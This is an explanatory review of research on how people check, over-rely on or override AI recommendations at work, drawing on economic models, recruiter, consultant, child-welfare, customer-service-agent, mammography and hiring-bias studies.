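Economists would ask whether a check pays for itself. As an illustration, let e be the system's error rate, d the chance that a check catches an error, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of a check. A check avoids an expected loss of e·d·L, so a worker who weighs the two checks only if

e·d·L > c

Suppose that a check catches 80% of errors (d = 0.8) and costs 4% of the loss from an error (c/L = 0.04). Checking is then worthwhile only while the error rate e is above 0.04 / 0.8, or 5%.

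| System's error rate | Does the worker check? | Final error rate | Total cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 2.0% | 0.060L |
| 6% | Yes | 1.2% | 0.052L |
| 4% | No | 4.0% | 0.040L |
| 1.2% | No | 1.2% | 0.012L |

When the system's error rate falls from 6% to 4%, final errors more than triple because the worker stops checking. Without checks, the system's error rate would have to fall to 1.2% to bring final errors back to their earlier level. But the total cost of checks and remaining errors falls from 0.052L to 0.040L. If the worker bears the whole loss, stopping is the right decision, since checking the 4% system would bring the total to 0.048L.

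Skipping checks becomes a problem when other people bear part of the loss. Suppose the system errs 8% of the time, each error causes a loss L, and the worker bears half of it. A check saves the worker an average of 0.032L but costs 0.04L, so the worker skips it. The total cost per decision is then 0.080L, compared with 0.056L with checks. In hiring, a wrongly rejected applicant bears much of the loss and has no say in whether the recruiter reads the CV.

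People also check less when they overrate the system. A worker who bears the entire loss from an error but believes the error rate is 4%, when it is really 8%, skips the same checks as a worker who knows the true rate but bears only half the loss.

The illustration assumes that checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one, but participants in the annotation experiment rejected many correct claims. If checking a right answer had a 2% chance of making it wrong, the error rate below which checking is no longer worthwhile would rise from 5% to about 7.3%.

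The threshold also affects how widely errors spread. Suppose two firms use the same system and their workers face the same costs. When the system's error rate is 6%, workers at both firms check, and if their checks are independent, the same error gets past both firms in 0.24% of cases. When it is 4%, neither firm's workers check, and the same error gets past both firms in 4% of cases. Each firm's own error rate slightly more than triples, while the rate of shared errors rises about 17-fold.

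### Paying people to stay alert

An employer could try to restore checking by penalizing the worker for mistakes. In the illustration, the worker's stake in each error has to exceed c / (e·d), which is 1.25L when the system errs 4% of the time, 5L at 1% and 50L at 0.1%. The more reliable the system, the more an employer has to pay for vigilance. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox in research described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

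Yin, Su and Li proved a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). If pay rises in a straight line with measured accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/e. More elaborate schemes can slow this growth, but if pay depends only on measured accuracy, the required amount still rises without limit as errors become rarer. An employer can avoid this by planting errors and rewarding people who catch them.

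The proof assumes workers who care only about money and effort and who know exactly how often the system fails. Doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect, so their vigilance may last longer than the theory predicts. Evidence on small payments is mixed. The £0.75 bonus in the annotation experiment made no difference, perhaps because only the top 10% could win it or because the task was too hard. But Shaw and Nave's combination of payment and immediate feedback helped people reject wrong advice.

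Paying more is only worthwhile if an uncaught error does enough damage. Otherwise an employer may sensibly rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures. In Bastani and Cachon's analysis, an employer may also prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

### Recruiters with better and worse systems

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, models how people choose whether to check an AI system's advice and tests the model on recruiters. In the model, a system sends a recruiter a signal about whether a candidate is good. The recruiter can follow the signal, or pay a cost C to investigate and find out for certain. Investigating is worthwhile only when the probability that the candidate is good, given the signal, is between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, for example, the recruiter investigates when that probability is between 10% and 90%.

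A more precise system produces more signals near 0% or 100%, so the recruiter investigates less. Accuracy is perfect with a useless system, because the recruiter always investigates, and with a flawless one, but lower in between. The two extremes are equally accurate because investigation in the model always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua notes that if recruiters were fallible, a flawless system would give better results than a useless one, although accuracy could still dip in the middle. The model also measures only accuracy, not the effort saved.

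Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to assess 44 résumés each for a job that required mathematics. The résumés came from an OECD survey that had tested people's numeracy, so the right answers were known. Recruiters worked without AI or with a system that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and Dell'Acqua told them how accurate it was. They practised on 12 résumés with feedback, and the other 32 counted. They earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. Dell'Acqua excluded from the analysis 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

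| System's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per résumé | Decisions that matched the system's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 72.3% | 20.2 | – |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30.2 | 53% |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 18.8 | 74% |
| Nearly 100% | 84.8% | 18.8 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% system spent nearly 40% less time on each résumé than those with the 75% system. They were also slightly less accurate, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.52). The claim that the better system led to worse choices depends on a second measure, which combined each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence. Recruiters with the worse system scored higher on that measure, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the adjustments.

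The time figures are clearer, but they do not quite show that people stopped paying attention. Recruiters with the 85% system spent about as long on each résumé as recruiters with no AI. Those with the 75% system spent ten seconds longer, perhaps because they were weighing its advice against their own reading. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit from the weaker system.

In the critical blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) draws a different lesson from the same numbers. Recruiters' changes lowered the 85% system's accuracy to 74.4%, so it would have done better alone. Collins concludes that people should leave simple predictions like these to the software. He also points out that recruiters were told one system had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording, rather than the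 stated percentages, could have caused the differences in behaviour. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort. The paper was still unpublished when he wrote in December 2024.

His argument is persuasive for this task. Recruiters working alone were wrong on more than a quarter of the résumés, so the model's assumption that effort leads to the right answer did not hold. Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about fact-checking. They found that the best mix of people and GPT-4o would have done better than full automation. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, they estimate that the best mix is only negligibly better than the AI alone. They also found that people's loss of effort was too small to make more precise AI advice harmful. A person's check is more valuable where the person has information that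 the system lacks.

### Overrating a more capable system

Dell’Acqua's recruiters knew how accurate their system was, but most people at work have to guess. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, a theoretical paper from August, modelled what happens when they guess wrong. A worker has a fixed number of hours, C, to divide among projects. Each project takes a set-up time t₀, after which the AI attempts it and the worker spends a time t reviewing and correcting the result. The project succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−αs − t), where s is the scale of the AI system and α is how effectively scale translates into success on that kind of task. The worker chooses t to maximise the expected number of successes:

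[1 − exp(−αs − t)] × C / (t + t₀)

More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. If workers know α, they review less as the system grows, and they take on and complete more projects. If they overestimate α by enough, they cut their reviews too quickly. In that case, the number of completed projects rises at first as the system grows but later falls, and it can drop below what they would complete without AI. It recovers once the AI is good enough to need no review.

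Suppose a worker has 100 hours, set-up takes one hour per project, and the worker believes that α is twice its true value. In this example, an hour of review fixes 63% of the AI's failures.

| AI's true success rate | Success rate the worker expects | Review time per project | Projects attempted | Projects completed | Completed with accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.15 hours | 47 | 32 | 32 |
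| 10% | 18% | 0.85 hours | 54 | 33 | 33 |
| 29% | 50% | None | 100 | 29 | 38 |
| 50% | 75% | None | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The worker completes fewer projects with the AI that succeeds 29% of the time than with the one that succeeds 10% of the time, and hands over 71 failed projects instead of 21. The model includes only completed projects, so it understates the harm when failed projects also cause damage.

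When a worker overestimates the AI, the employer loses more than the worker does. The employer pays for the AI on every project attempted, so it would prefer more review and fewer attempts even if the worker's beliefs were accurate. Overestimation widens the gap between what the employer prefers and what the worker does, whereas a mild underestimate can increase profit because the worker reviews more.

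Qi and Wang argue that experience will not necessarily correct people's overestimates of an AI system. A system's ability varies from task to task, new versions arrive within months, and people often learn whether the AI was right only when they follow its advice. But the result depends on the worker continuing to overestimate the system by the same factor as it becomes more capable, and someone who saw most of their projects fail would presumably start reviewing the AI's work again. The risk is greater where failures take months to appear or affect somebody else.

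Qi and Wang did not test the model on workers, and the fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues made the opposite error, relying too much on their own judgement. The model predicts that when people underestimate a system, a larger system still raises output, but more slowly than it could.

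## Do the same patterns appear in real workplaces?

Workplace studies show the same two mistakes as the laboratory experiments. Some people accept wrong recommendations (over-reliance), and others reject correct ones (under-reliance).

### Consultants and a case that GPT-4 got wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026, *Organization Science*) reports a randomised experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a task unaided, then a similar one without AI, with GPT-4 (the leading model at the time of the experiment, in 2023), or with GPT-4 and short training in writing prompts.

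About half of the consultants developed a new shoe, from first ideas to a marketing plan, in 18 steps that GPT-4 had handled well in pretests. Graders scored the work of consultants with GPT-4 about 30% higher than the control group's, or 34% higher if they had also received the training. Consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more of the steps and worked about 25% faster.

The other 373 consultants got a business case that the researchers had designed so that the model would get it wrong. They had to advise a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands could grow most, using a spreadsheet and notes from staff interviews. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given all the material.

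| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Access to GPT-4 reduced the consultants' correct answers by about 16% (13.9 of 84.5 points), or 29% with the training. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the equivalent reduction was 31% on puzzles the chatbot got wrong. The harm was of a similar order even though the consultants had more expertise and more to lose, since the firm considered their performance when setting annual bonuses. The training seems to have increased the harm, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

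The graders, who did not know the right answer, found the recommendations that consultants wrote with AI more persuasive, including the wrong ones. A manager who judges a memo by how well it is argued would therefore be less likely to stop a wrong recommendation if the writer had used AI.

The result comes from one case, which the researchers refined until the model failed on it, so it does not show how often consultants meet such cases. A current model might well solve that case. Dell'Acqua and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the model's uneven ability, because it can excel at one task and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person. That is plausible, but no consultant in the experiment used AI for both kinds of task, so the experiment did not test whether success on the first makes people careless on the second.

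### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were harder to mislead. They decide whether each call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to estimate two risks: that the child will be placed outside the home, and that someone will call about the child again. The screen shows one score from 1 to 20, the highest for any child in the call on either risk. If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the screen marked the call as a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

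The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros instead of the correct values, so staff had been seeing wrong scores. Most were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared both sets with what staff decided. They analysed 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction, leaving out those the county was required to investigate.

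Staff did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, probably because the county had no capacity for more, but they chose different calls afterwards. For calls whose correct score put them in the mandatory group, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

When the displayed score was too low, staff largely made up for it. Among calls shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the rest. Calls that belonged in the mandatory group were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score staff saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. As a partial check on these decisions, the social workers who then visited families in the same 11-to-15 band opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with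 15% of the others.

Staff did less well when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all the calls that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. The average for all calls was 45%, so the mistaken marks may have led to some needless investigations. But the wrongly marked calls probably also looked more worrying than the average call.

Staff could have produced these results without noticing the fault. They had heard the call and could open the family's records, which were correct even when the score was not. Anyone who formed a view from those sources and gave the score moderate weight would have produced the same pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and they ask whether people hired later would do as well. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. Reasons might have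 exposed the fault, or they might have persuaded staff they did not need to open the records.

The case is unusually informative because nobody planned it and the stakes were real. However, a "wrong" score here means one that differs from what the model should have displayed. Even a correct score is only a forecast and does not establish whether a particular child was in danger.

### People who ignore good advice

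Overrides helped in Allegheny County because staff had information that the faulty score left out. In other workplaces, most overrides make the result worse.

An American car parts retailer used a tool that flagged slow-selling products for removal from its stores. The company's buyers rejected more than half of the suggestions, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) reports a trial in which the company followed the buyers' overrides in randomly chosen stores and ignored them in others. Over 12 months and across more than 30,000 products, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

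For products new to the market, though, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. A new part has no sales history for the tool to learn from, but buyers can ask their suppliers how it is selling to car dealers. Buyers also overrode the tool on older products, about which it had plenty of data and their contacts had little to add. Their overrides would have helped the company if they had limited them to new parts.

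Bail judges seem to have a similar difficulty. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random.

In Alibaba's warehouses, packers departed from the software's instructions on 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes packers who knew a better solution from those who found the instructions too awkward to follow exactly. The researchers treated the departures as a fault in the instructions. Their new algorithm predicted when a packer would switch to a larger box and changed the instructions in advance. In a randomised trial, this cut switching on the affected packages from 29.5% to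 23.8% and packing time by 4.5%.

It can also be sensible to ignore a recommendation that serves someone else's goal. *Algorithm Aversion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied a large Asian ride-hailing platform that advised drivers where to wait for passengers. Drivers were less likely to follow advice that clashed with their own experience of that place and time, or with what other drivers were doing. But the algorithm was designed to make the whole platform more efficient, so what looked like under-reliance may have been drivers protecting their own earnings.

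People may also reject good advice in order to look competent. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations. An evaluator would help decide who got a second, better-paid job. When the evaluator could see only their accuracy, workers changed their answer to match the AI's in 30.5% of cases. When the evaluator could also see how often they did this, the rate fell to 26.2% and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers knew that the evaluator was supposed to judge them only on how accurate they would be in the next session, which also used AI.

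Their worry was realistic. When Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, they marked a colleague down slightly more for accepting three extra recommendations than for giving one wrong answer. An employer who tracks acceptance rates to catch over-reliance could therefore lead staff to reject good advice.

### Supervising an AI agent

In the cases so far, a person makes each decision with advice from a system. An AI agent instead carries out a task itself, while a person watches and steps in when needed. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies this arrangement in an experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. The company randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an agent that handled some standard enquiries, while they answered the remaining chats themselves. The other 345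 workers answered all their chats themselves.

Across all chats, the agent made service about 3% faster, with no clear change in customer ratings or in how often customers returned with the same problem. For the standard enquiries the agent could handle, chats were about 15% shorter, but ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. On the other chats, the supervising workers got slightly better ratings than the control group (by 0.09 points), apparently because they could give those chats more attention.

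The agent handled 11,069 chats. A monitoring algorithm called in the supervisor when it detected a problem beyond the agent's abilities or a frustrated customer. Supervisors could also step in on their own initiative, but did so in only 12.3% of chats. The algorithm prompted about four in five takeovers. Wang and colleagues matched each of the agent's chats to a similar one that a worker in the control group had handled alone.

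| What happened in the chat | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm called for help with a technical problem | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm called for help with a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 50% longer | Up 6.0 points | Down 0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points (p < 0.1) | Down 0.52 |
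| Nobody stepped in | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

The durations here are the regression results converted from a logarithmic scale. Wang and colleagues read the coefficients directly as percentages, which exaggerates the time saved when nobody stepped in (they report 64.6%) and understates the delays.

Supervisors made up for the agent's technical failures but did little for customers who were already annoyed. After taking over those chats, they sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers thought these conversations were beyond repair, and that the algorithm had called them in too late. The comparison may exaggerate the damage, because angry customers give low ratings whoever serves them. The researchers could match chats on the type of problem and the customer's history, but not on whether the customer would have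 become angry with a human worker too.

Pay may also explain why the supervisors seldom stepped in. They earned a fee multiplied by a quality bonus for chats they handled themselves, but a flat fee for enquiries open to the agent, whether they or the agent did the work. Stepping in early earned them nothing extra and took time from chats that could earn a quality bonus. The experiment did not vary pay, so it cannot show how much this mattered.

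The 35% of chats in which neither the algorithm nor the supervisor reacted look like omission errors, because customers rated them much lower than similar chats with a human worker. But these customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Many of them probably got a correct answer and disliked the way the agent wrote, in which case stepping in would have improved only their mood.

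Coding agents record what their users approve. Anthropic's Claude Code asks for permission before actions such as running a command, unless the user has switched on automatic approval. In a 2026 article on its automatic mode, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these requests. A total acceptance rate cannot show over-reliance, and a log cannot show whether anyone read the request.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stopping it when something looked wrong. That could be a better use of attention, or they could be missing errors that don't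 look wrong. People who dislike the tool also stop using it, so the experienced group probably contains more people who trusted it from the start.

### A deployment where outcomes held up

The best evidence that AI support can work at scale comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial in which AI support raised cancer detection and cut the reading workload. Software gave each image in the AI group a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or the usual two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The trial's design therefore did not leave radiologists to decide how much to rely on the system.

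Under this arrangement, if the software gives a low score to an image that shows a cancer, only one radiologist sees it, and that person may expect to find nothing. Cancers missed this way would show up as interval cancers, the ones found between screening rounds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), the trial's final report in *The Lancet*, compared the two groups over two years.

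The slightly lower rate in the AI group amounts to 82 interval cancers compared with 93, or 12% fewer, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The trial aimed to show that AI support would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. It narrowly met that aim, with a confidence interval running from 35% fewer to 18% more. Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were invasive, large or of an aggressive type, but Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons only as descriptive.

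Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group (p = 0.031), with the same rate of correct all-clears (98.5%). Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* reports that screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but that the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early could save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Extra detections raise the percentage caught whether or not they prevent harm, so the number of interval cancers is the safer measure.

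The trial covered one national programme, one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and most of the radiologists were experienced, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. Experienced radiologists were the hardest to mislead in the mammography experiment with planted errors. A screening service with junior staff or older machines might not get the same results.

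The MASAI trial measured the overall results of AI-supported screening and did not count how often radiologists accepted a wrong mark or missed a cancer because the software had not flagged it. Such errors probably occurred, as they did in the small British eye-tracking study, but the trial shows that they were not common enough to cancel out the benefits.

### What workers report

Surveys cover many more kinds of work than experiments can, but they depend on what people notice about themselves. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research collected 936 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking about it, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more.

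This fits the annotation experiment, in which people with a favourable view of AI let more errors through. But Lee and colleagues did not check the quality of anyone's work. Someone who is confident in the AI because it has always formatted their references correctly has good reason to think less about the next list. The survey also cannot establish that confidence reduces thinking, since people may trust the AI most on tasks they never thought hard about.

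In *AI Decision Bias Risk Among European Managers*, Radu (2026) classifies 30.9% of 7,637 managers and supervisors in 28 European countries as at high risk of making biased decisions through AI. To be in this group, they had to report spending at least four hours a day on the internet and having a good deal of influence at work. The survey is large, but its data come from 2022 and 2023 and contain nothing about AI use, so the figure measures the share of managers who are influential and spend a lot of time online.

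Even a survey with the right questions would miss errors that respondents never noticed. Respondents may also hide how much they use AI. Almog cites an experiment in which people under-reported their AI use in a university survey, although little was at stake.

### Why over-reliance is hard to tell from justified trust

A researcher cannot tell careless staff from staff who have a good system without knowing which recommendations were wrong. Employers seldom know whether rejecting an applicant was a mistake. When a child-protection hotline closes a call, nobody visits the family to check whether the child was safe, and nobody learns whether a defendant would have come back for trial if the judge keeps them in jail.

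The workplace studies got around this in different ways. The consultants' case had a known answer. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the recalculated score in place of the truth. The car-parts retailer randomised whether overrides took effect and compared the profits, so it did not need to know the right decision for any single product. This last method works well where an employer can safely ignore some of its staff's decisions, but it gives only the average value of overrides. Only the separate figures for new and old products showed that the buyers were good at part of the job.

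Time is the other difficulty. The consultant experiment lasted a single session, and the Alibaba trial 17 days. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 took account of how people's behaviour changes as they use a system repeatedly. They propose measuring several effects separately. The immediate effect (δ) is the change in outcomes when someone gets the system for the first time. The habituation effect (Δ) is the difference between someone who has used it all along and someone who has just received it. Together they make up the overall effect (τ) of having the system rather than never having it:

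τ = δ + Δ

Suppose a doctor is right in 70% of cases alone, 80% when first given the system and 74% after a year of using it. The immediate effect is +10 percentage points, the habituation effect is −6 and the overall effect is +4. A trial that lasted one afternoon would measure only the 10-point gain. If the doctor instead learned where the system fails and reached 85% after a year, the same trial would understate the benefit by 5 points.

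Wang and Baiocchi also list the effect of past use on people's unaided work after they lose the system, compared with people who never had it. This effect can distort trials that switch the system on for some cases and off for others with the same doctor. If a doctor's accuracy is 74% with the system, but their unaided accuracy has slipped from 70% to 66% through lack of practice, such a trial would report a gain of 8 points instead of 4. Wang and Baiocchi recommend giving some people the system throughout and others never, while the rest start or stop using it at different times.

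## Do biased recommendations make people's own decisions biased?

People who use a biased system may copy its recommendations while they can see them, or they may learn its bias and keep applying it when they decide alone. Correcting the software stops the copying but would not remove a learned bias.

Researchers detect copying by comparing decisions that people make with and without a recommendation in front of them. To detect learned bias, they have to look at decisions people make before they see the system's answer or after they lose the system. Among other effects, Wang and Baiocchi want trials to measure how people decide after they lose the system.

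### Choosing between equally good candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, measured copying by having 528 online participants in the US screen résumés for 16 occupations, half well paid (such as nurse practitioner) and half poorly paid (such as housekeeper). For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. A pretest had shown these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, to catch participants who weren't paying attention. Names and memberships of student and heritage groups signalled race, and all the candidates were men. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two people from one racial group and one from the other, so the researchers recorded which group got two.

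Every participant did this four times, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The researchers simulated the AI. For the moderate bias, they either used the rates at which three real language models had preferred White candidates or reversed those rates to favor the other group. The severely biased system recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

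| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs: system favours White candidates | Well-paid jobs: participants do | Poorly paid jobs: system favours White candidates | Poorly paid jobs: participants do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
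| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. With moderately biased advice, their choices stayed within about six percentage points of the system's. When the bias was severe, their choices were a little less skewed than the system's, but for well-paid jobs the share who favoured White candidates still moved from about half to 90% or 9%, depending on which group the system favoured. Severity seems to have changed how many recommendations favoured the same group, but not how readily people followed each one.

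This copying is not over-reliance in the strict sense, because when four candidates are equally good, no single recommendation is wrong and accepting one does not hurt the employer. The bias is visible only across many decisions, and each participant saw three sets of recommendations. A recruiter who read every résumé carefully and used the system only to break ties would still reproduce almost all of its bias. Training people to catch mistakes in individual recommendations would therefore not help.

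Some participants took an implicit-association test before screening the résumés, and the others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people pair words or pictures, in this case racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use it in bias training. Taking the test first raised the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by 13%. These participants selected Black and Hispanic candidates more often for well-paid jobs, and preferred Asian candidates 12.6% less often for poorly paid jobs.

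That result is weaker than it sounds. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the job's status (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons behind the 13% was significant. Wilson and colleagues found no significant evidence that the test changed how closely people followed the AI. The test may have shifted everyone's choices a little, whether or not the AI was biased. Participants' scores did not predict their decisions, so if taking the test helped, it probably did so by bringing stereotypes to mind.

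The researchers dropped 774 of the 2,300 screening decisions, 345 because participants had picked the unqualified candidate and 429 because an error had distorted the recommendations in the first wave. The participants were not recruiters, and nobody got or lost a job. The 90% figure is best read as describing people who have little reason to prefer one candidate over another and nothing at stake.

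### HR and banking professionals

People with relevant jobs and some money at stake followed the system far less. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The EU AI Act relies on people in jobs like these to catch discriminatory recommendations.

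The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, and also received a loan of 100 points that grew to 300, then chose how much to repay. The HR professionals then chose whom to hire for the adding task, and the bankers chose whom to lend to. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants, described by gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and picked one from each pair. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

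A third of the professionals decided alone. The rest saw grades from one of two machine-learning systems: a "generic" one that used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, and a "fair" one that left both out. The researchers told these participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals' choices matched even the strongest recommendations only 55% of the time. With two applicants to choose from, tossing a coin would match the system 50% of the time. If a fraction a of choices follow the system and the rest are independent of it, the match rate is a + (1 − a)/2. A rate of 55% then implies that about 10% of the choices followed the system. For the 90% match rate in the résumé experiment, the formula gives 80%.

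The professionals overseeing the AI systems in this experiment usually did not follow the recommendations of either kind of system. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, states that overseers were equally likely to follow both kinds but gives no rate, so a reader could easily conclude that they usually followed both. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper on the same experiment, describes their behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a system's advice, rather than automation bias.

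The bankers seem to have lost money by ignoring the AI's advice. Their choices were no better than random ones, with or without AI. Bankers with the generic system got back about 110 points per loan and would have got 120 by following it. The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers trained the systems on the same applicants and did not test them on new ones.

Even so, the systems changed who got chosen. Professionals working alone tended to favour women, but this tendency disappeared with the fair system. With the generic system, male professionals went from favouring women to favouring men, and Italian applicants became less likely to be chosen. The accounts differ on the overall gender result. The conference paper describes a switch to discrimination against women, whereas one part of the full report describes a smaller gender gap with either system than without AI.

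A follow rate of 55% is too low to explain the fair system's effect alone. If the system decided a tenth of the choices, the lean towards women should have shrunk by about a tenth instead of disappearing. Chance may account for some of the difference. But the professionals also saw a table of how important each criterion was to the system's recommendations, and the fair system's table marked gender as irrelevant. That may have changed how they weighed gender in every choice. If so, showing people a system's criteria can influence them even when they reject its recommendation.

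Professionals who had said before the task that they favoured women or Italians chose those applicants more often. This link was about as strong with the fair system, the generic system or no system. The fair system also left German professionals' bias against Italians unchanged.

Several things could explain why the results of the two experiments differ so much. The professionals saw applicants who differed in ways they cared about. They had also just written down their preferences, which may have committed them to their own view. And they saw a grade for every characteristic, so they could dispute the system's reasons. Neither experiment varied these features separately.

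### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may also accept recommendations mainly when they fit a stereotype, which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call selective adherence. They asked participants to make decisions about teachers, using a prediction of each teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance from either source when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

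Selective adherence, in which people follow advice more often when it fits a stereotype, can make decisions biased even when the system treats groups equally. Suppose a system wrongly recommends rejecting 100 good applicants from each of two groups. If reviewers accept 80 of these recommendations in the stereotyped group and 50 in the other, the stereotyped group loses 30 more interviews. Neither the average acceptance rate for wrong advice, 65%, nor an audit of the software alone would show this difference.

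The evidence for the pattern is mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find it in a later study with Dutch civil servants, which they ran soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits. They suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, but the original result might also have been a fluke or specific to the general public.

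The résumé experiment found no overall support for selective adherence. Participants followed severely biased advice about equally often when it fitted the stereotype of White people in high-status jobs and when it went against it (90% and 91% for well-paid jobs, 86% and 85% for poorly paid ones). Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant showed the opposite of selective adherence. Severe bias moved their choices by an average of only 4 points when it matched the stereotype, but by 49 points when it went against it. This analysis was exploratory, and participants rated the recommendations only after they had finished. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist a bias they recognise. This fits a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias.

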